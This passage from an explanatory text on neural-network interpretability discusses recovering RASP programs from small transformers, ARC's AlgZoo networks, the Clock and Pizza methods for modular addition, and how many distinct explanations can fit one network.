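The programs are written in a dialect of RASP, with the select, aggregate and element-wise operations described earlier. In this dialect, select scores the positions instead of marking some of them, and an extra operation, project, turns a variable into scores for the next token. As before, each program starts with the tokens and their positions.

The first step rewrites the network as a program without changing its outputs. A transformer's residual stream adds everything into one vector, whereas the program keeps a separate variable for each route the information could have taken. In a model with one layer and one head, the head can match tokens or positions with tokens or positions, which takes four select lines, and it can pass on either tokens or positions, which takes two aggregate lines. With the MLP and the outputs, the program has 13 lines. The rewrite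 is exact only if a fixed multiplication can replace the network's rescaling step, which normally divides the activations by a number that depends on the input.

The number of routes grows very quickly with depth. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the input to 2,000 after the third layer. Each head in the fourth layer then needs a select line for every pair of these variables, which is four million lines per head. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines. (The researchers never write it out, because they prune it in stages, starting with large groups of lines.)

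Pruning puts a gate on each connection and trains the gates to close wherever this barely changes the network's outputs. A closed gate passes on a constant, so the connection no longer carries information about the input to later parts. The researchers then try to replace the surviving parts with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". This worked for 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations in the final programs, so people still had to interpret most of the parts.

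Huang and colleagues accept a program if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs, where an input counts as a match only if the predictions agree at every scored position. For finding the most common letter in a string, the program shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three. It averages the tokens to get each letter's share of the string, uses the shares as scores, and picks the letter with the highest score. The program for a one-layer network trained on the same task started at 56 lines and was reduced to an equivalent program.

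### Brackets up to four deep

In another task, the network reads a string of brackets nested at most four deep, such as "(()())". After each bracket, it has to mark which symbols could come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. A person might do this by keeping count of the brackets that are still open.

The program recovered from a one-layer network has four lines:

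1. Average all the tokens so far, with equal weight. This gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker, a special token that begins every string.
2. Apply a function to the three shares to get a score for each possible next symbol.
3. Pass the scores on unchanged.
4. Allow every symbol whose score is positive.

An average gives only proportions, so it does not normally reveal how many brackets are open. But the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share of $n$ tokens is $1/n$, and the function in line 2 can use that share as a unit for counting open brackets. If $s$, $o$ and $c$ are the shares of the start marker, opening brackets and closing brackets, the function allows an opening bracket when $o - c < 4s$, a closing bracket when $o > c$, and the end of the string when $o = c$.

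| String so far | $s$ | $o$ | $c$ | Brackets still open | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (() | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1 | Opening or closing |
| (((( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | Closing |
| (()) | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | Opening or end |

This is a general procedure for the task, although it keeps no running count. It computes the depth at each position from scratch and can do so for all positions at once.

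The three rules are the researchers' interpretation of line 2. No operation in the library replaced that function, so they inspected its outputs on sample inputs. Line 1 gives the same shares for "()" and ")(", so the program would allow the string to end after either. We don't know whether the network would make this mistake too, because it received only valid strings, both in training and when the researchers measured the match.

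The networks for brackets nested up to two deep and up to twelve deep yielded more complicated variants, in which opening and closing brackets have different weights in the average. The network for depth three made no errors in the tests but yielded no program, because a fixed multiplication could not replace its rescaling step. It may well use a similar algorithm that the method can't extract.

### Where the method worked

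Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks were algorithmic ones, such as sorting and copying, and formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, like the nested brackets. The table gives results for the best network they trained on each task.

| Tasks | Handled longer inputs | Of these, yielded a program | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, yielded a program |
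|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This supports the conjecture, discussed in the section on new inputs, that transformers succeed on longer inputs when they have learned a short RASP program. The pattern was less consistent when the researchers retrained networks from ten random starting points for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. At least three of these networks yielded a program but failed on longer inputs. On one copying task, all ten networks handled longer inputs, but only seven yielded a program.

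The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because a program had to match the network at lengths up to 150, including lengths at which a failing network's answers might follow no pattern. The researchers therefore took six networks that were almost perfect at the trained lengths and poor beyond them, and required a match only at the trained lengths. Three of the six could then be simplified. The other three are good candidates for networks that answer correctly without a short general procedure, although the method may have missed such a procedure. The network for binary addition is not a candidate, because it got only half of the sums right even at the trained lengths.

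Each of these networks learned a single task from scratch. They also used a separate learned vector for each position, whereas most current language models encode positions differently. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be reduced to a short program, because its training text is so varied, but suggest that it might contain short sub-programs. Their best evidence is that the program they recovered for copying a string without repeated symbols has the same two steps as the induction heads in real language models. They leave extracting programs from language models to future work.

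### A network with 432 weights

A 90% match can leave a lot unexplained. On strings of 101 to 150 tokens, the network for brackets nested up to four deep was right 98.3% of the time. Following the three rules exactly would produce no mistakes, so the rules can't explain the 1.7% it got wrong.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, sets a much stricter standard. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that ARC trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC put substantial effort into a network with 432 weights but failed to understand it fully. By comparison, the bracket network has roughly 800,000 weights.

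The 432-weight network is recurrent. It reads ten numbers one at a time, updates 16 neurons after each, and then gives the position of the second-largest number. It is right about 95% of the time. Some of its parts are easy to follow. Two of the neurons, which we can call $p$ and $q$, keep track of the largest number so far. When a new number $x$ arrives, their values become approximately

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + q, \qquad q_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\ x - p - q)$$

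The sum of the two is then the larger of $x$ and the old sum. If the network reads 3, 5 and 4, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0), and the sums are 3, 5 and 5. A few other neurons hold the maximum of the numbers with one recent number left out. This is useful because when the omitted number is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. But ARC could not combine these pieces into an explanation of the network's accuracy.

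ARC uses "explanation" to mean an estimate of the network's performance deduced from its weights, without running it on examples. For a network that chooses among ten positions, "10% accuracy" is a very crude estimate of this kind. One way to judge an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC beat sampling for a ten-weight network that picks the smaller of two numbers. A short calculation from the weights showed that the network errs about once in 13,000 cases. Measuring that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of samples.

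ARC's "surprise accounting" scores an explanation of a network by adding up, in bits, how surprising the results of any checks it relies on are and how surprising the network's accuracy remains given the explanation. ARC considers the network fully understood only if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. A brute-force check of every case could therefore predict the accuracy perfectly and still fail this test, because it relies on too many separate results.

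In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described the collection as uninterpreted and proposed matching sampling as a practical intermediate target.

ARC's failure doesn't contradict the success with brackets, because the two groups ask for different things. We can know that someone uses column addition without being able to predict how often they will slip, so ARC's standard is stricter than we need to say that a network runs an algorithm. The stricter standard is still useful, because a program that matches a network on 90% of inputs could be missing a different mechanism that handles the rest or helps with all of them.

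### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on the same task may learn different algorithms. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different starting points to find the most common letter. After pruning, the networks had seven different circuits, but all seven circuits yielded the same program. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, seven networks yielded four different programs.

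The best-known case is modular addition. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied places numbers on circles and adds their angles by multiplying cosines and sines. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues called this method the Clock. They found that other networks learn either a method they called the Pizza or more complex procedures, according to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics.

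The Pizza method adds the two points on a circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. If the two angles are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then

$$\cos\alpha + \cos\beta = 2\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

$$\sin\alpha + \sin\beta = 2\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

The new point therefore lies at half the combined angle, or directly opposite. For 80 + 50 with frequency 14, adding (0.85, −0.53) and (0.34, 0.94) gives (1.19, 0.41), which is at 19.1°. Doubling this gives 38.2°, the position of the correct answer, 17. If the point lands on the opposite side, doubling still gives the right angle, because the extra half turn becomes a full turn.

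The factor $\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}$ distinguishes this method from the Clock method. When two numbers lie almost opposite each other on a circle, their points nearly cancel and that circle provides little information about the sum. The Clock method doesn't have this weakness. A researcher can therefore tell the two kinds of network apart by checking whether their scores depend on the difference between the two inputs, even if both kinds answer every question correctly and a probe would find circles in both.

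This variety makes it risky to generalise from one network to another, but in principle it's no harder to say what a given network does.

### One network, thousands of accounts

A more serious problem arises if several accounts fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of logic gates compute XOR. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either is true.

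The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers applied the two main strategies that people use to interpret networks:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible subset of the network on its own, and 85 subsets computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned logic gates to the neurons of each subset in every way that was consistent with the activations. There were about 536 ways per subset, or 45,543 in total.
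- **Algorithm first.** They took two combinations of gates and searched for neurons that matched the intermediate values under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each combination.

The triviality theorem in the section on changing internal values relies on very complicated maps. The maps in this experiment only sort activations into ranges that stand for 0 and 1, so allowing only simple maps would not have solved the problem.

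One neuron can fit two logic gates. Suppose it adds its two inputs, so its value is 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). The neuron computes "or" if we set the threshold for "true" between 0 and 1, and "and" if we set it between 1 and 2.

The example also suggests that some of the 45,543 accounts conflict less than the count implies. The neuron holds a sum, and "or" and "and" are both rough descriptions of it. XOR is also unusually easy to fit, because it has only four possible inputs. Two-digit addition has 10,000, which should rule out many more accounts.

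Larger networks had more readings, however. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings from the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in this experiment had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Language models are much larger, which could mean more readings, and are trained on far more tasks, which could mean fewer. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

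### What a dead salmon has to do with it

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks produces similar results and needs similar safeguards.

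One safeguard is to repeat an analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If $m$ of $B$ random copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

$$\frac{1+m}{B+1}$$

so 20 copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. In one test, probes read from every layer of BERT whether a film review was positive, and did much better than guessing. But on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. Random layers still pass on information about the words in a review, and a probe can use it.

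This check catches explanations that would fit any network. It doesn't help when several explanations fit the trained network and none fit random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards this as the deeper problem and distinguishes two causes. One is underspecification, where the allowed explanations are so flexible that the data fit more than one of them, as with a very powerful probe. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms and each would be enough to produce the behavior by itself.

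A tiny network illustrates overdetermination. Its input is 0 or 1, two neurons A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If we remove only one neuron, the output is still correct. So three circuits pass the usual test: A alone, B alone, and both together.

A different experiment can distinguish them. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. A circuit with only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Similarly, setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both. We knew which interventions to try here, but they are hard to find in a large network, where a backup mechanism may become active only on certain inputs.

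The paper therefore asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. The overall error of an explanation $e$ is its average error over the questions:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer that } e \text{ predicts})\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question, such as what the network would output if we set A to 1, and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, researchers should report all of them.

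Researchers can also look for a claim that the surviving explanations share. For example, we can accept that Llama builds a code for the sum without deciding whether angles or local rules better describe a given neuron.

### Choosing the simplest account

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data, and we could do the same with circuits and programs. In the tiny network, however, A alone and B alone are tied for the simplest circuit, and there is no impartial way to choose between them because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. Neither is a complete description, because the network uses both neurons. Méloux and colleagues likewise report that simplicity was not enough to identify a single explanation in their experiments.

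Which program counts as simpler also depends on what we measure. Of Shaw and colleagues' two programs for parity, one has fewer rules and the other needs fewer layers. Choosing the one with fewer rules would have been wrong, but we know this only from the mistakes that the trained networks made on longer strings.

Simplicity works better against underspecification. The non-linear map that seemed to find an algorithm for tracking names in an untrained model had a lot of freedom to fit its data. A function of three shares, like the one in the bracket program, has much less. Simplicity is a reasonable basis for excluding explanations that could fit almost anything, but choosing among the rest takes further experiments.

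### Several accounts at different levels

Two accounts can also both be true if they describe different levels, as in Marr's example of the cash register. This works fairly well for the Clock and the Pizza. Both place numbers on circles and find the position of the sum, so they are the same method at that level, but at a finer level they differ in how they find it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* goes further and argues that networks with apparently different solutions share one abstract algorithm.

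This reply is much less convincing for XOR. Méloux and colleagues compared only accounts at the level of logic gates, and counted two as incompatible if they differed in their gates or in where those gates were located. We can resolve the conflict over the neuron that adds its inputs by describing the neuron more precisely, but that replaces "or" and "and" with a third account. To keep one of the two, we have to look at what later neurons do with the value. If they respond only to whether it is above zero, "or" is the better description.

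To use the reply properly, we need a way to tell whether two accounts really differ. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, one network that runs the Clock method but not the Pizza method is enough to show that the two methods differ. Sun and Toneva show that the definition gives absurd results unless we first choose a level of detail.

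Nobody can examine every possible network, so they approximate the definition with a test on two networks:

1. Make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task. The variants should still use the same method.
2. Measure how similar two networks are by how well a linear map converts the activations of one into those of the other.
3. For each network, check whether one of its own variants or the other network is more similar to it.

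If the two networks use the same method, their own variants should be more similar only about half the time, and the score is 1. If their own variants are always more similar, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on six hand-written methods for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the methods sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. The researchers made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same method scored high, pairs with different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting method averaged 0.01. The test can therefore show how similar two methods are, as well as whether they are the same.

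Sun and Toneva then compared language models on working out which of two people receives something, as in the sentences about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The scores were consistent with that finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not confidently explain why.

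If this test is reliable, researchers could study a small model in detail and then check whether a large one uses the same method. But they first have to know which parts they can alter safely. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that others had already found, and the XOR experiments show that such circuits may not be unique. The test also compares two networks, so it can't show which of two accounts of a single network is correct.
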